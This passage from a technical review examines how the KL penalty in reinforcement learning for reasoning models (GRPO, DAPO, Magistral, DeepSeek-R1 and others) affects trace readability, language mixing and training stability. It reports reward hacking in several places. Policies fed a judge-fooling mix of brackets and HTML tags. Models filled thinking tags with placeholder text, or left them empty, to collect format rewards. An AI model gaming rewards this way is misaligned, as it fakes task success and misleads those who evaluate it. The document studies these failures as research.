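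A single token can also produce a large penalty. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.00001 where the reference gives it 0.1. The ratio is 10,000, so if the policy writes that token, the penalty pushes its probability up with a force of about 1, even at β = 0.0001. Such tokens are rare, but a batch of 4,096 responses can contain some 20 million tokens. A few of these rare tokens could cause the kind of unexpected spikes in KL divergence that the team saw when progress stalled, although the team did not trace the spikes to particular tokens.

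A hard reset copies the current policy into the reference. In the example, the divergence falls from 1,000 nats to zero, and the penalty from 0.1 to zero. The policy itself does not change, so its traces look the same immediately after the reset as before. The team also cleared the optimizer's state, the running averages of past gradients that it uses to compute weight changes. They used their judgement to decide when to reset, mostly doing so when validation scores fell or stopped improving.

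The evidence that resets helped comes from comparing a reset with a longer Run 1. When the team extended Run 1 without a reset, its score on Codeforces, a set of programming-competition problems, dropped sharply. After a reset with the same settings, validation scores improved again. The reset changed both the reference and the optimizer, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered. An overly strong penalty should keep a policy from changing much, which explains a plateau better than a sudden drop on one benchmark.

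Resets also did not keep performance improving indefinitely. A follow-up paper, *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), reported that ProRL's mathematics performance levelled off after about 3,000 steps and then declined, even though the framework included periodic resets. Raising the number of responses per question from 16 to 512 produced further gains, so at least some of the stalling seems to have had little to do with the reference model.

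### Does the starting model decide?

*Scaling Up RL* replies directly to DAPO and three other recipes that argue for removing the KL penalty. The NVIDIA team accepts that models diverge during training on reasoning tasks, but thinks the argument applies mostly to base models without supervised fine-tuning. Their own starting model was "already capable of generating coherent CoT outputs", and they say the penalty still helps with stability and entropy in such a model.

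Skywork's recipe, one of the three others, also started from a model that already reasoned coherently. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) lists DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a larger version of the model NVIDIA used, as the starting point of Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model. The Skywork team nevertheless came to the opposite conclusion from NVIDIA, after seeing the penalty pull their policy back towards its reference.

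In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) later trained NVIDIA's starting model for 4,380 steps with no KL penalty, no resets and the same settings throughout. It averaged 54.87 per cent on nine mathematics benchmarks, against 53.08 for the second version of ProRL, with about half the computation. Entropy fluctuated between 1.0 and 1.6 late in training but did not collapse. A model that starts out coherent can evidently train for a long time without the penalty and remain stable and accurate, at least in mathematics.

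JustRL trained only on mathematics and used a lower temperature, a narrower clipping band and half the learning rate, so it is not a matched test of the penalty. It also did not score readability. Average response length fell from about 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 within the first thousand steps, without an explicit length penalty. As with Dr. GRPO, the shorter responses are not necessarily easier to read.

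Experiments with instruction-tuned models suggest that the reward matters as much as the starting point. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, using either a rule-based reward or a reward from a language model that judged the answer. The accuracies below are for β = 0 and β = 0.05.

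| Model and reward | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, rule-based | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| 1.5B, rule-based | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| 0.5B, language-model judge | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| 1.5B, language-model judge | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the rule-based reward, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and made little difference to the larger one. With the judge, it prevented the larger model from failing almost completely. Ackermann and colleagues found that the policy without a penalty produced excessive brackets and new HTML tags, to which the judge wrongly gave high scores. This resembles the 2019 result with the sentiment classifier. NVIDIA's rule-based checks were harder to exploit this way, and its β was 500 times smaller.

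The same experiment came close to measuring readability, because its judge was instructed to score both correctness and the coherence of the reasoning trace from 1 to 5. But only the correctness score entered the reward, and the published comparisons are of accuracy.

None of this refutes the starting-model argument as it applies to readability. *Scaling Up RL* describes its starting model as coherent, but the benefits it claims for the KL penalty are stability and entropy.

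### An ablation judged on entropy

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* includes the comparison needed to test how the KL penalty affects readability. Its study of entropy collapse describes two runs of standard GRPO, one with β = 0 and the other with β = 0.0001. Their descriptions differ only in the penalty. Two more runs tested DAPO's higher clipping limit and an entropy bonus that switches on and off to hold entropy at a target level.

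The team judged these runs by entropy. Without any countermeasure, entropy dropped sharply early in training and stayed low. The penalty, the wider clipping and the bonus all reduced the collapse "to varying degrees". The team presented the result as training curves, gave no figures in the text for the size of the effect, and did not mention repeating the runs with other random seeds. They credited the combination of wider clipping and a KL penalty with keeping the model's output coherent and of high quality, but reported no measurement of coherence.

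Entropy is a poor substitute for a measure of readability, as it was for DAPO. The run with the penalty could have had both higher entropy and messier traces.

It is also a little surprising that such a small penalty had a visible effect. In the crude model from the first section, with a β of 0.0001, the steady pull on a feature that doesn't affect the answer would need about 100 million pushes to match random variation. He and colleagues count 2,450 training steps for the first version of ProRL. At 4,096 responses per step, that is about 10 million pushes if each response counts as one, so the pull would be only about a third as large as the random variation.

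The form of the gradient may explain part of the effect. Averaged over the tokens that the policy writes, the penalty's term in the coefficient above becomes

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}-1\right)\nabla\log\pi\right]=-\beta\,\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

Training reduces KL(reference ‖ policy), whereas the stated objective contains KL(policy ‖ reference). The version used in training is large when the policy stops producing text that the reference often produces, and smaller when the policy starts producing text that the reference rarely produces.

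With two possible tokens, the swapped divergence is 2.8 nats if one token's probability falls from 0.5 in the reference to 0.001 in the policy, but 0.7 nats if it rises from 0.001 to 0.5. The penalty as implemented therefore preserves variety better than it keeps out strange words. This fits the reported effect on entropy and is a reason not to expect an equally clear effect on readability.

### Repeated answers in Run 3

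The one visible failure of output quality in *Scaling Up RL* occurred while the KL penalty was on. In Run 3, responses suddenly grew longer after the team added instruction-following problems, mainly because the model repeated its answers and failed to write the token that ends a response. In Runs 4 and 5, the team lowered the reward for responses that did not end correctly, and responses became modestly shorter.

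The penalty could hardly have prevented this. Suppose that after a finished answer the reference model stops with a probability of 0.99, while the policy continues half the time. The first extra token then has a KL estimate of about 2.9 and adds a penalty of only 0.0003. Once the answer has appeared several times, the reference model also gives a high probability to another copy, so each further copy adds almost no penalty. A policy that repeated a correct answer until it reached the length limit may also have kept its full reward, depending on how the checker treated truncated responses.

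The report doesn't state what share of responses looped, or whether the loops also affected the reasoning before the answer. It also doesn't include a matching run without the penalty, which might have looped earlier, later or not at all. Still, the episode shows that a penalty of this size doesn't reliably prevent repetition. The team noticed the problem because they were monitoring length. As in the DAPO runs, such monitoring could miss a change in readability that didn't affect length or accuracy.

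### What a reset does to cumulative drift

Each reset makes the current policy the new reference, so the penalty no longer counts earlier drift. Suppose a stray word has a probability of 0.001 in the original model, and training raises it to 0.01, then 0.1, then 0.5, with a reset after each of the first two stages. The final KL estimate for that word would be 5.2 against the original model, but it is 0.8 against the latest reference. The penalty limits drift within each stage, but nothing limits the total, and after a reset the KL curve shows only the distance from the latest copy. Teams could still track the total by keeping the original model and periodically comparing the policy against it.

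Other teams have deliberately built the same property into their recipes. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that rewards shorter reasoning and refreshes the reference at regular intervals. The moving reference is meant to prevent a single large drift, in which the policy might learn to stop early and forget how to reason. It would not prevent a gradual drift into clipped, note-like traces, because each refresh makes the current policy the new reference.

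Ackermann and colleagues extend the formula for the best penalised policy to training with resets. If every stage reaches its optimum before the next reset, the exponential factors multiply, and after k stages

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_1(y\mid x)\,e^{\,k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π₁ is the original model. This is the optimum of a single run with a coefficient of β/k. The three resets that *Scaling Up RL* places in particular runs make four stages, which would be equivalent to a β of 0.000025. With ever more resets the coefficient approaches zero.

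In this ideal case, training with any number of resets preserves the original model's odds between a clean derivation and a garbled one with the same answer, as a single penalised run does. If resets do harm, it is because real stages stop far from the optimum. Suppose random variation or a faulty update has lowered those odds from a thousand to one to ten to one by the time of a reset. With the original reference, the penalty would have kept pulling them back towards a thousand to one, but after the reset it pulls them towards ten to one.

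In practice, resets do not behave like a weaker penalty. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and found that neither a smaller fixed β nor one that shrank on a schedule matched the results with resets. They attribute the difference to long stages settling in regions where small changes to the weights barely affect the reward and where the reward model is more accurate. Their summaries were short and a learned model scored them, so the result may not carry over to long reasoning traces with rule-based rewards.

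### Later measurements of the released model

No later study appears to have scored the readability of the released model's traces. Wu and colleagues, some of whom work at NVIDIA, measured other properties on mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 54.5 per cent in the starting model to 65.4 per cent after training, and average response length fell from 10,422 tokens to 6,479. Token-level entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, so the trained model was somewhat less certain of each next token, although its final answers varied less. *DiffAdapt* (2025) found that the model's entropy was higher on very easy and very hard problems than on those in between.

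Wu and colleagues also measured perplexity, but on traces that other models had written. On AIME 2024 problems that only the starting model had solved, Claude Sonnet 4's traces had a perplexity of 1.70 under the starting model and 2.12 under the trained one. On problems that neither had solved, perplexity rose from 8.76 to 14.91. These increases correspond to about 0.2 and 0.5 nats per token. On Olympiad problems that only the trained model had solved, perplexity fell from 1.65 to 1.38.

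These figures compare the trained model with the original across all the resets, which the training curves cannot do. They show that training lowered the probability the model assigns to some of another model's reasoning and raised it for some of the rest, but they do not measure how readable the model's own traces are. NVIDIA's starting and released models are both public, so anyone could sample traces from the two on the same problems and have people grade them without knowing which model wrote which. This would measure the effect of the whole recipe, but isolating the effect of the penalty would still require the traces from the two GRPO runs in the entropy study.

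## Language mixing with and without the penalty: Magistral and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Mistral, a French AI company, dropped the KL penalty for its Magistral models and reported early traces that mixed three languages. DeepSeek kept a weak penalty when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero but still reported traces that mixed two, so the penalty was not enough to prevent mixing in that model. Neither company published how often this happened.

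### Magistral

*Magistral* (2025) describes two reasoning models. Mistral trained the larger one, Magistral Medium, to reason using reinforcement learning alone, starting from Mistral Medium 3 Instruct, which it had already tuned to follow instructions. This training raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 26.8 to 73.6 per cent.

Mistral removed the penalty entirely, arguing that the policy diverges substantially anyway and that keeping a copy of the reference model uses more compute than the team thought justified. DAPO had already made the point about divergence, and Dr. GRPO the point about compute. Mistral gives no figures for the divergence.

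In early experiments without any language constraint, the team often saw outputs that mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. They describe these outputs as coherent but undesirable for users. They don't say in the paper whether these runs had already dropped the KL penalty, though this seems likely.

Mistral addressed language mixing with a language-consistency reward. The team translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages. A program stripped formulas and code from the problem, the trace and the answer, and a classifier then labelled the language of each. If all three labels matched, the response received an extra 0.1, compared with 0.9 for a correct answer. Mistral reports that the model then switched languages minimally and maintained its performance on reasoning tasks, but it doesn't publish a comparison run without the reward.

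The classifier gives one label to the whole trace, so a long English derivation with a few stray Chinese words would probably still receive the bonus. The claim of minimal switching therefore rests more on the team's observations than on the reward.

Magistral Medium scored lower on translations of AIME 2024 than on the English original, with scores ranging from 69.3 per cent in Spanish to 63.7 per cent in Chinese. Mistral suggests that the constraint on the reasoning language may be responsible. However, the model that Magistral Medium was trained from showed a roughly similar drop, so the gap does not measure how much the language reward lowered performance.

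Magistral's published ablations vary the training domain, the batch size and the normalisation of advantages, among other things, but none restores the KL penalty. Besides removing the penalty, the recipe adopts DAPO's averaging over tokens and wider clipping band. Magistral therefore gives no evidence that removing the penalty caused the language mixing.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero in January 2025 and later published an expanded account in *Nature*. It trained the model directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base, with rewards for correct answers and for putting the reasoning inside the required tags, but no reward for language. DeepSeek reports that the traces were hard to read and occasionally mixed English and Chinese within a single trace.

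Language mixing arose in DeepSeek-R1-Zero with a KL penalty in place. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the KL coefficient was 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps in a run of 10,400 steps.

These replacements may have weakened the penalty's effect. At 512 responses per step, there were about 205,000 responses between replacements. In the crude model from the first section, with one push per response, the penalty's steady pull on a feature that doesn't affect the answer would reach only about 45 per cent of the typical random variation in that time. With a fixed reference, it would have reached about 2.3 times the random variation by the end of the run.

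For the successor model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek responded to the mixing by fine-tuning the base model on edited traces from DeepSeek-R1-Zero rather than by strengthening the penalty. It sampled traces and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Annotators rewrote some of them in a more conversational style, and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote others using the annotators' versions as examples. DeepSeek-V3 also translated traces into the language of the question.

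The fine-tuned model scored 59.0 per cent on AIME 2024, against 77.9 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small dataset, and the next stage of reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0. That stage kept β at 0.001 and the interval between replacements at 400 steps. It also added a language reward equal to the share of words in the trace in the target language.

To test this reward, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without it. Language consistency gradually deteriorated without the reward and stayed stable with it. With the reward, scores were comparable in mathematics and slightly lower in coding. DeepSeek gives no KL coefficient for this test, though it used 0.001 in the runs for which it lists one.

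The test started from a 7B model that DeepSeek had distilled from data it had cleaned of mixed-language traces, so this reference model probably wrote mostly in one language. Mixing still increased during training, which makes a habit inherited from the reference unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### The language reward and the penalty

The reports from the two companies cover all four combinations of a weak penalty or none with a language reward or none.

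| | No language reward | Language reward |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.001 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero: occasional mixing of English and Chinese | DeepSeek-R1, first stage: less mixing, but some remained |
| β = 0 | Magistral, early runs (probably no penalty): frequent mixing of English, Chinese and Russian | Magistral Medium: minimal mixing |

Language mixing was a problem in both Mistral's and DeepSeek's training without a language reward, and both companies controlled it by adding one. A KL penalty of 0.001 was therefore not enough to prevent mixing, at least when the reference model was replaced regularly, as in DeepSeek's training.

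We can't tell from the table whether the weak penalty reduced mixing. DeepSeek says mixing happened "occasionally" and Mistral says "frequently", which is consistent with a reduction, but neither company counted how often it happened, and they trained different models on different problems. DeepSeek also writes in the same paper that traces often mixed languages in a later stage, especially when the training questions were in several languages.

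Some of the traces DeepSeek sampled from the checkpoint trained with the language reward were still chaotic and hard to read. The company discarded traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

A language reward can be much stronger than a weak KL penalty because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. Suppose all sixteen responses to a question are correct, eight traces are entirely in English, and the other eight have 10 per cent of their words in Chinese. Under DeepSeek's rule, the rewards differ by 0.1 and have a standard deviation of 0.05, so the English traces get an advantage of +1 and the mixed ones −1. The language reward then pushes down each Chinese word with a weight of 1, compared with at most 0.001 for the KL penalty. If half the traces of each kind had the wrong answer, the language reward would still contribute a weight of about 0.1.

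*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a later recipe, uses a much stricter rule in the stage that trains on human preferences. If the prompt is entirely in English and the response contains any non-English tokens, in the trace or the summary after it, the response's reward is set to 10 below the lowest in the batch. This rule catches stray words that Mistral's classifier would probably miss.

Language rewards can lower accuracy when the questions are not in English. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 base models on mathematics questions in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. They compared a reward for correctness alone with one that added Mistral's language bonus of 0.1. The accuracies below are averages over the five languages on MMATH, a multilingual mathematics benchmark.

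| Reward | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.9% | 40.0% |
| Correctness and language bonus | 26.8% | 31.8% |
| Gradually rising language requirement | 33.0% | 38.3% |

The bonus lowered scores by six to eight points. The last row shows the team's own method, which avoided most of this loss by requiring only 10 per cent of the reasoning steps to be in the language of the question at first and raising this to 95 per cent during training. Mistral may have noticed little loss because nine tenths of its problems stayed in English, where the model only has to keep reasoning in its strongest language to earn the reward.

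### Cross-lingual collapse

Neither Mistral nor DeepSeek published the share of foreign words in its models' traces during training. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) measures this in smaller experiments. The researchers translated GSM8K into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian, and trained three small instruction-tuned models on the translations with GRPO. Of the three, OLMo 2 had learned mostly from English text, while Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 had broader multilingual training.

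For each trace, a program removed the formulas, split the rest into words and classified each word by its script. The target word ratio is the share of words in the script of the question's language. Before training, the ratio was at least 75 per cent for every combination of model and language on GSM8K. The table gives the ratio after training, with the accuracy gain in brackets, in percentage points.

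| Language | OLMo 2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.3% (+34.3) | 94.1% (+7.4) | 92.9% (+1.3) |
| Japanese | 2.3% (+45.4) | 96.4% (+6.6) | 95.8% (+7.5) |
| Korean | 14.3% (+39.9) | 82.4% (+14.5) | 94.3% (+3.5) |
| Thai | 1.4% (+27.2) | 84.1% (+16.3) | 8.3% (+31.7) |
| Ukrainian | 0.3% (+37.8) | 0.3% (+17.1) | 99.3% (+4.9) |

In seven of the fifteen runs, the traces switched almost entirely to English, a change the researchers call cross-lingual collapse. These runs also had the seven largest accuracy gains. In the Ukrainian run with Llama, the switch happened between about steps 100 and 250, and accuracy rose sharply over the same steps.

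The researchers' explanation is that the model sometimes happens to answer in English during training, and those attempts are right more often. When they are, the outcome reward reinforces every token in them, and so also the choice of language. A test with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on Chinese questions supports this. Before training, the model solved 35.8 per cent of problems when asked in English but not when asked in Chinese. After training, when it answered Chinese questions in English, that figure was 9.9 per cent.

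The paper doesn't state β or report runs that vary it. The researchers slightly modified another project's settings in verl, and verl's guide turns the KL loss on for GRPO. The runs probably used a weak penalty, but without the value of β they can't count as evidence for either side of the comparison.

The study also measures something related to readability but distinct from it, since a collapsed trace can be easy to follow. In one example, the trace works through a Japanese question about flowers in a vase in clear English, with numbered steps, and reaches the right answer of 15. An English speaker would find this easier to read than the original Japanese trace, but the person who asked the question might not be able to read it at all.

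An average word ratio also can't distinguish a model that writes half its traces in English from one that mixes the two languages in every trace. This hardly matters at 0.3 per cent, but it does for the intermediate values. The researchers read some of the traces and found real mixing as well, such as Korean sentences under English headings like "Initial Investment". Some caution is needed with the exact figures, because an appendix gives different ratios for a few of the results on a harder test, including 29.8 per cent instead of 0.1 for OLMo in Ukrainian.

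### What a change of language costs under the penalty

A policy can change the language of its traces with very little KL divergence. The Ukrainian run with Llama reached 70.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 62 to 64 per cent when the researchers rewarded Ukrainian words or discarded samples that were mostly in English. Reasoning in English therefore raised accuracy by about eight points.

If the reference model opens one trace in ten in English, and then continues in English just as the policy does, a policy that always opens in English diverges from it by ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, over the whole trace. At β = 0.001 the penalty is 0.0023, equivalent to about a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy. The penalty would cancel the eight-point gain only at a β of around 0.03, close to the 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO's rescaling of rewards and the form of its KL gradient would both raise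 the β needed.

In principle, even a weak KL penalty discourages frequent mixing within a trace much more than it discourages a complete change of language. If a trace contains twenty switches, each of which the reference model would make one time in a hundred, a policy that always makes them diverges from the reference by about 92 nats. At β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.09, equivalent to nine points of accuracy.

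DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages anyway, and there are plausible reasons why the penalty had less effect than this calculation suggests. In GRPO's gradient, the penalty's push against each language switch is at most β. The reference may also have mixed languages somewhat from the start, and each time it was replaced with a policy that mixed more, the penalty for further mixing would have fallen.

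### Rival causes

The languages in the pretraining data affect which language the traces drift into. DeepSeek suggests that DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese because its base model had learned mostly from text in those two languages. In the collapse experiments, OLMo switched to English on questions in all five languages, and the 7-billion-parameter version did the same in both of the languages tested. In those same two languages, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model kept more than 90 per cent of its words in the language of the question. But pretraining doesn't explain every case. Llama collapsed in Ukrainian but not in Thai, while Qwen did the opposite.

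Pretraining also explains language mixing less completely in Magistral Medium, which started from an instruction-tuned model. Such a model would normally answer in the user's language, so a KL penalty would have kept Magistral Medium close to a starting model that mixed languages less than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did.

Harder problems can make an otherwise stable model switch languages. Qwen still wrote 94.0 per cent of its words in Korean after 2,000 updates on GSM8K alone. When the researchers mixed in about 7,000 harder problems, the share fell to 14.5 per cent, and accuracy on MATH500, the harder test set, rose from 27.1 to 46.7 per cent. When they instead fine-tuned the model on Korean solutions to the same problems, it kept 96.8 per cent of its words in Korean. The drift therefore required both hard problems and a training method that rewarded correct solutions in any language.

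Magistral's team made the training data harder as the model improved, so comparing Magistral's traces with another recipe's would also require accounting for differences in the problems.

Entropy is another candidate. The collapse study reports that sampling with higher entropy makes the drift worse, presumably because the policy samples other languages more often. Mistral set its upper clipping limit between 1.26 and 1.28 to keep entropy up, and found that telling the model to be "as casual and as long as you want" raised it further. DeepSeek used a clip ratio of 10 in the first stage of DeepSeek-R1, which nominally lets a token's probability rise elevenfold in one round. A token with a probability of 0.001 could then pass 0.5 in the third round, compared with the 26th under DAPO's limit. Clipping at that ratio would have done little to slow the spread of a rare foreign word.

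The KL penalty's effect on entropy is ambiguous here, because the variety it helps preserve includes any foreign words the reference model sometimes uses.

Mixing may also persist because it is useful. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared responses with and without a switch at a given point and found that switching could improve the answer, worsen it or make no difference. On Chinese prompts, models free to mix languages did significantly better than models restricted to one. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) examined more than 80,000 traces and found that accurate switching and a more even mix of languages correlated with correct answers, while dense switching correlated with wrong ones. However, hard problems could cause both dense switching and errors.

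As with other features of a trace, removing a weak KL penalty should most affect the language switches that contribute nothing to the answer, but none of these studies tested this.

The lack of a language reward has the best experimental support of these causes, because DeepSeek, Wang and colleagues, and the collapse study all compared runs with and without one. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model on traces in the five target languages, after which about 83 per cent of its reasoning steps were in the language of the question. Reinforcement learning for correctness alone then reduced this to about 1 per cent.

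Wang and colleagues also report one of the few direct observations of the penalty's effect on language. Their method trains a model to move away from English, starting from one they had fine-tuned partly on English traces with 30 per cent of the steps translated. They found that the initial KL constraint slowed this change, so they used a β of 0.001 and reset the reference model whenever the KL loss exceeded 0.2. They give no figures for the effect. Their observation suggests that the penalty can slow a change of language, although in this case the team wanted the model to move away from English.

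## Other recipes and ablations: what was measured when the penalty was switched off

Several smaller projects ran the comparison that is missing from DAPO and Magistral, training the same model with and without the KL penalty. They measured translation quality, benchmark accuracy, response length or formatting, but not how readable the traces were. Depending on the task, removing the penalty made little difference, helped at first and hurt later, or broke the training run.

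### Translation

In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models to translate between English and Chinese. The model reasons inside one pair of tags and puts its translation inside another. A response in the wrong format gets a reward of −3, and a well-formed one gets 1 plus a score for translation quality.

In the version used to test the penalty, the score comes from COMETKiwi, a neural network trained on human judgements of translations. Dr. GRPO's argument for dropping the penalty assumes that a rule-based program checks the answer, so it doesn't cover this case.

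The team tested the 7-billion-parameter model three times, with the KL penalty coefficient β set to 0.01 or 0. One pass over 13,130 examples, at eight per step, takes about 1,640 steps. Without the penalty, responses first became shorter, then fluctuated and grew longer. The penalty limited this growth but had little effect on the gain in COMETKiwi. Much of that gain came before step 400, when responses had not yet grown much.

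Feng and colleagues dropped the penalty for their main models. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on COMETKiwi improved from 63.4 to 72.1 on that metric when translating into Chinese, but its BLEU score, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation, fell from 31.1 to 23.1. They attribute the fall to freer wording, and a separate learned metric did rise. They don't report BLEU for the runs with the penalty, so we can't tell whether the penalty would have limited the fall.

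These runs would have been a good place to look for changes in readability. In the crude model from the first section, a β of 0.01 over about 105,000 responses gives the penalty a steady pull about three times as large as the random variation. The penalty should therefore have affected any features of the traces that made no difference to the reward, of which there were probably many. On translation into Chinese, a version trained without the thinking step scored 69.6 on COMETKiwi, against 69.4 with it. If the trace contributes so little to the translation, the policy could garble it with little loss in quality.

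The team's statements about the traces come from examples. On language pairs outside the training data, the traces were in English at the start of training and in the target language, Japanese or Chinese, by step 1,600. This is the reverse of cross-lingual collapse, in which traces moved towards English. The team trained these models at β = 0 and shows no matching traces from a run with the penalty.

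The content also varied with the starting model. Feng and colleagues describe Qwen's traces as coherent, though sometimes only a sentence long. Models from the Llama and Tower families often filled the thinking tags with placeholder text, which was enough to earn the format reward.

### Images and text

In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty on Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a model that takes images as well as text. They trained it on 20,000 problems, with eight responses to each, but don't give the value of β. The scores below are for MathVista and MathVerse, two sets of mathematics problems with pictures.

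| Benchmark | Starting model | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, overall | 57.8 | 64.1 | 60.5 |
| Statistical reasoning | 73.8 | 78.1 | 69.4 |
| Arithmetic reasoning | 51.0 | 61.8 | 61.7 |
| Textbook questions | 60.1 | 58.9 | 58.2 |
| Questions about images | 47.5 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| MathVerse | 35.0 | 38.9 | 37.5 |

Among the MathVista categories listed, only statistical reasoning shows a clear gap between the runs with and without the penalty. In that category, the model trained with the penalty scored lower after training than before. A penalty that keeps a model close to its reference shouldn't by itself make the model worse than the reference, so some of this gap may be due to chance.

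The scores also don't show how performance changed during training. The paper reports that training without the penalty brought rapid early gains and then a decline, while training with it was slower but steadier. An earlier sentence in the paper attributes both a decline and a steady rise to the model with the penalty, which must be a slip. The table probably lists each run's best score, because the team's own method scores 66.1 both there and in a separate comparison of peak accuracy.

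The model trained with the penalty consistently scored higher on two general benchmarks. Hong and colleagues conclude that the model trained without it was forgetting earlier knowledge. They did not test whether it had also lost the ability to write clearly.

Their own method, APO, relaxes the penalty only for right answers to hard questions. If a share d of the responses to a question is wrong, each right response has its β multiplied by

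$$f(d)=1-e^{\,e(d-1)}$$

With one right answer in eight, the factor is about 0.29, while the correct response's advantage is about +2.6. This makes sense for learning, since a rare success may need wording that the reference model seldom produces. But any stray words in that response are also strongly reinforced and only weakly penalised. If removing the penalty harms readability, this method could do some of the same harm while keeping the penalty's benefits for general knowledge.

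The paper includes one example trace from a model trained with ordinary GRPO. The team describes the trace as full of redundant information and blames this for the wrong answer. They don't say whether that model was trained with a KL penalty.

In text-only mathematics the penalty seems to matter less. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports that removing it made a relatively small difference to Qwen3-1.7B under each of three training methods. With ordinary GRPO and no penalty, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 41.5 to 54.0 per cent, and average length fell from 825 to 779 tokens. The paper takes the small difference as a sign that the model stayed close to its starting point, but two models can be equally accurate and write very differently.

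### What collapsed in the visual-spatial runs

Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim in favour of the penalty, in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*. They trained Qwen2-VL models to answer questions about videos of rooms, such as how many chairs there are or how far apart two objects are. They report that setting β to 0 easily led to "training collapse", and that β = 0.0001 was enough to prevent it.

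Their evidence is a plot of the format reward in one run with the penalty and one without. This reward is 1 if the response puts its reasoning and answer inside the required tags, and 0 otherwise. The collapse they document is therefore a failure of formatting. They don't report the collapsed run's accuracy or print any of its text. The model may have written nonsense, or it may have written clear sentences and left out a tag, since both would score 0.

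The plot must also come from the 2-billion-parameter model, because the team trained the 7-billion-parameter version only to give short answers without reasoning, and those runs had no format reward.

It is surprising that such a small β had any effect. The team sampled 14 responses to each question. In the crude model, the penalty's steady pull after one pass over about 100,000 questions is only about an eighth as large as the random variation. But that calculation applies only to features that don't affect the reward, and here the reward favoured correct formatting.

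The penalty may have helped the policy recover from bad updates. Suppose a few such updates leave all 14 responses to most questions without the right tags. If the checker also needs the tags to find the answer, every response to those questions gets the same reward, so their advantages are all zero and these questions give the policy no reward signal to learn from. The KL penalty would still pull the policy towards the reference model, which sometimes used the tags.

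The size of β may hardly matter in that situation, because common optimizers such as Adam scale each update by the recent size of the gradients. A small gradient can therefore still move the weights once it is the only one left. Liao and colleagues suggest only that the nature of visual-spatial problems may be responsible. If the explanation above is right, the result is a good reason to keep a small penalty in fragile runs, but it gives little evidence about whether the penalty keeps ordinary traces readable.

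A high format reward doesn't guarantee a readable trace either. The team found responses that met the format requirement with an empty pair of thinking tags followed by an answer. When they added a reward for length, some responses contained more tags but no meaningful reasoning. Their default setting was β = 0.0001, so the penalty was probably on at the time.

### Removal on the authority of earlier papers

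Other teams followed earlier papers in setting β to zero. *UloRL* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a Tencent recipe for very long responses, lists the removal among the changes it adopts from DAPO and gives no further reason. *Gazal-R1* (Adly, Samy and Fawzy, 2025), a report on a medical model, gives three reasons. Two are the ones Mistral gave, divergence and the resources a reference model requires, and the third is that recent studies demonstrate that stable training doesn't need the penalty.

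The medical report cites *DAPO* for the claim that the KL penalty is unnecessary and presents this as a finding, but *DAPO* only asserted it.

DAPO's argument describes a base model with a rule-based checker, and neither recipe matches that case. Gazal-R1 started from Qwen3-32B, which the team first fine-tuned on more than 100,000 structured medical examples, so its reference model had a reasoning style the team had deliberately taught it. UloRL started from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which already reasoned well, and used a trained language model to decide whether two answers matched.

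UloRL raised that model's score on AIME 2025 from 70.9 to 82.8 per cent with responses of up to 128,000 tokens. Du and colleagues report accuracy and entropy, and compare results at different length limits, but don't discuss readability. A trace of 128,000 tokens is about as long as a novel, so few people would read one in full, and they could easily miss nonsense in the middle.

### A garbled episode in Gazal-R1

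The Gazal-R1 report gives one of the most specific descriptions of unreadable text from a run without the KL penalty. Around step 526, the model began to put double asterisks around nearly every word and add meaningless phrases and filler, and its reasoning became inconsistent. It recovered as training continued. The team also writes that removing the penalty kept training stable.

The episode shows that a model trained at β = 0 can produce badly garbled text even when it starts from a carefully fine-tuned model, but the missing penalty is only one of several possible causes. The recipe also raised the upper clipping limit to 1.28, as DAPO did, and rewarded longer wrong answers more than shorter ones. The team meant this reward to encourage deeper exploration, but it also rewards padding such as asterisks and filler, which add tokens without adding content.

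Another possible cause is repetition in the training data. The team's sample of the data ran out at about step 469, so the trouble may have started soon after the model began seeing the same questions again. A second run with a small β and everything else unchanged would have helped separate these explanations.

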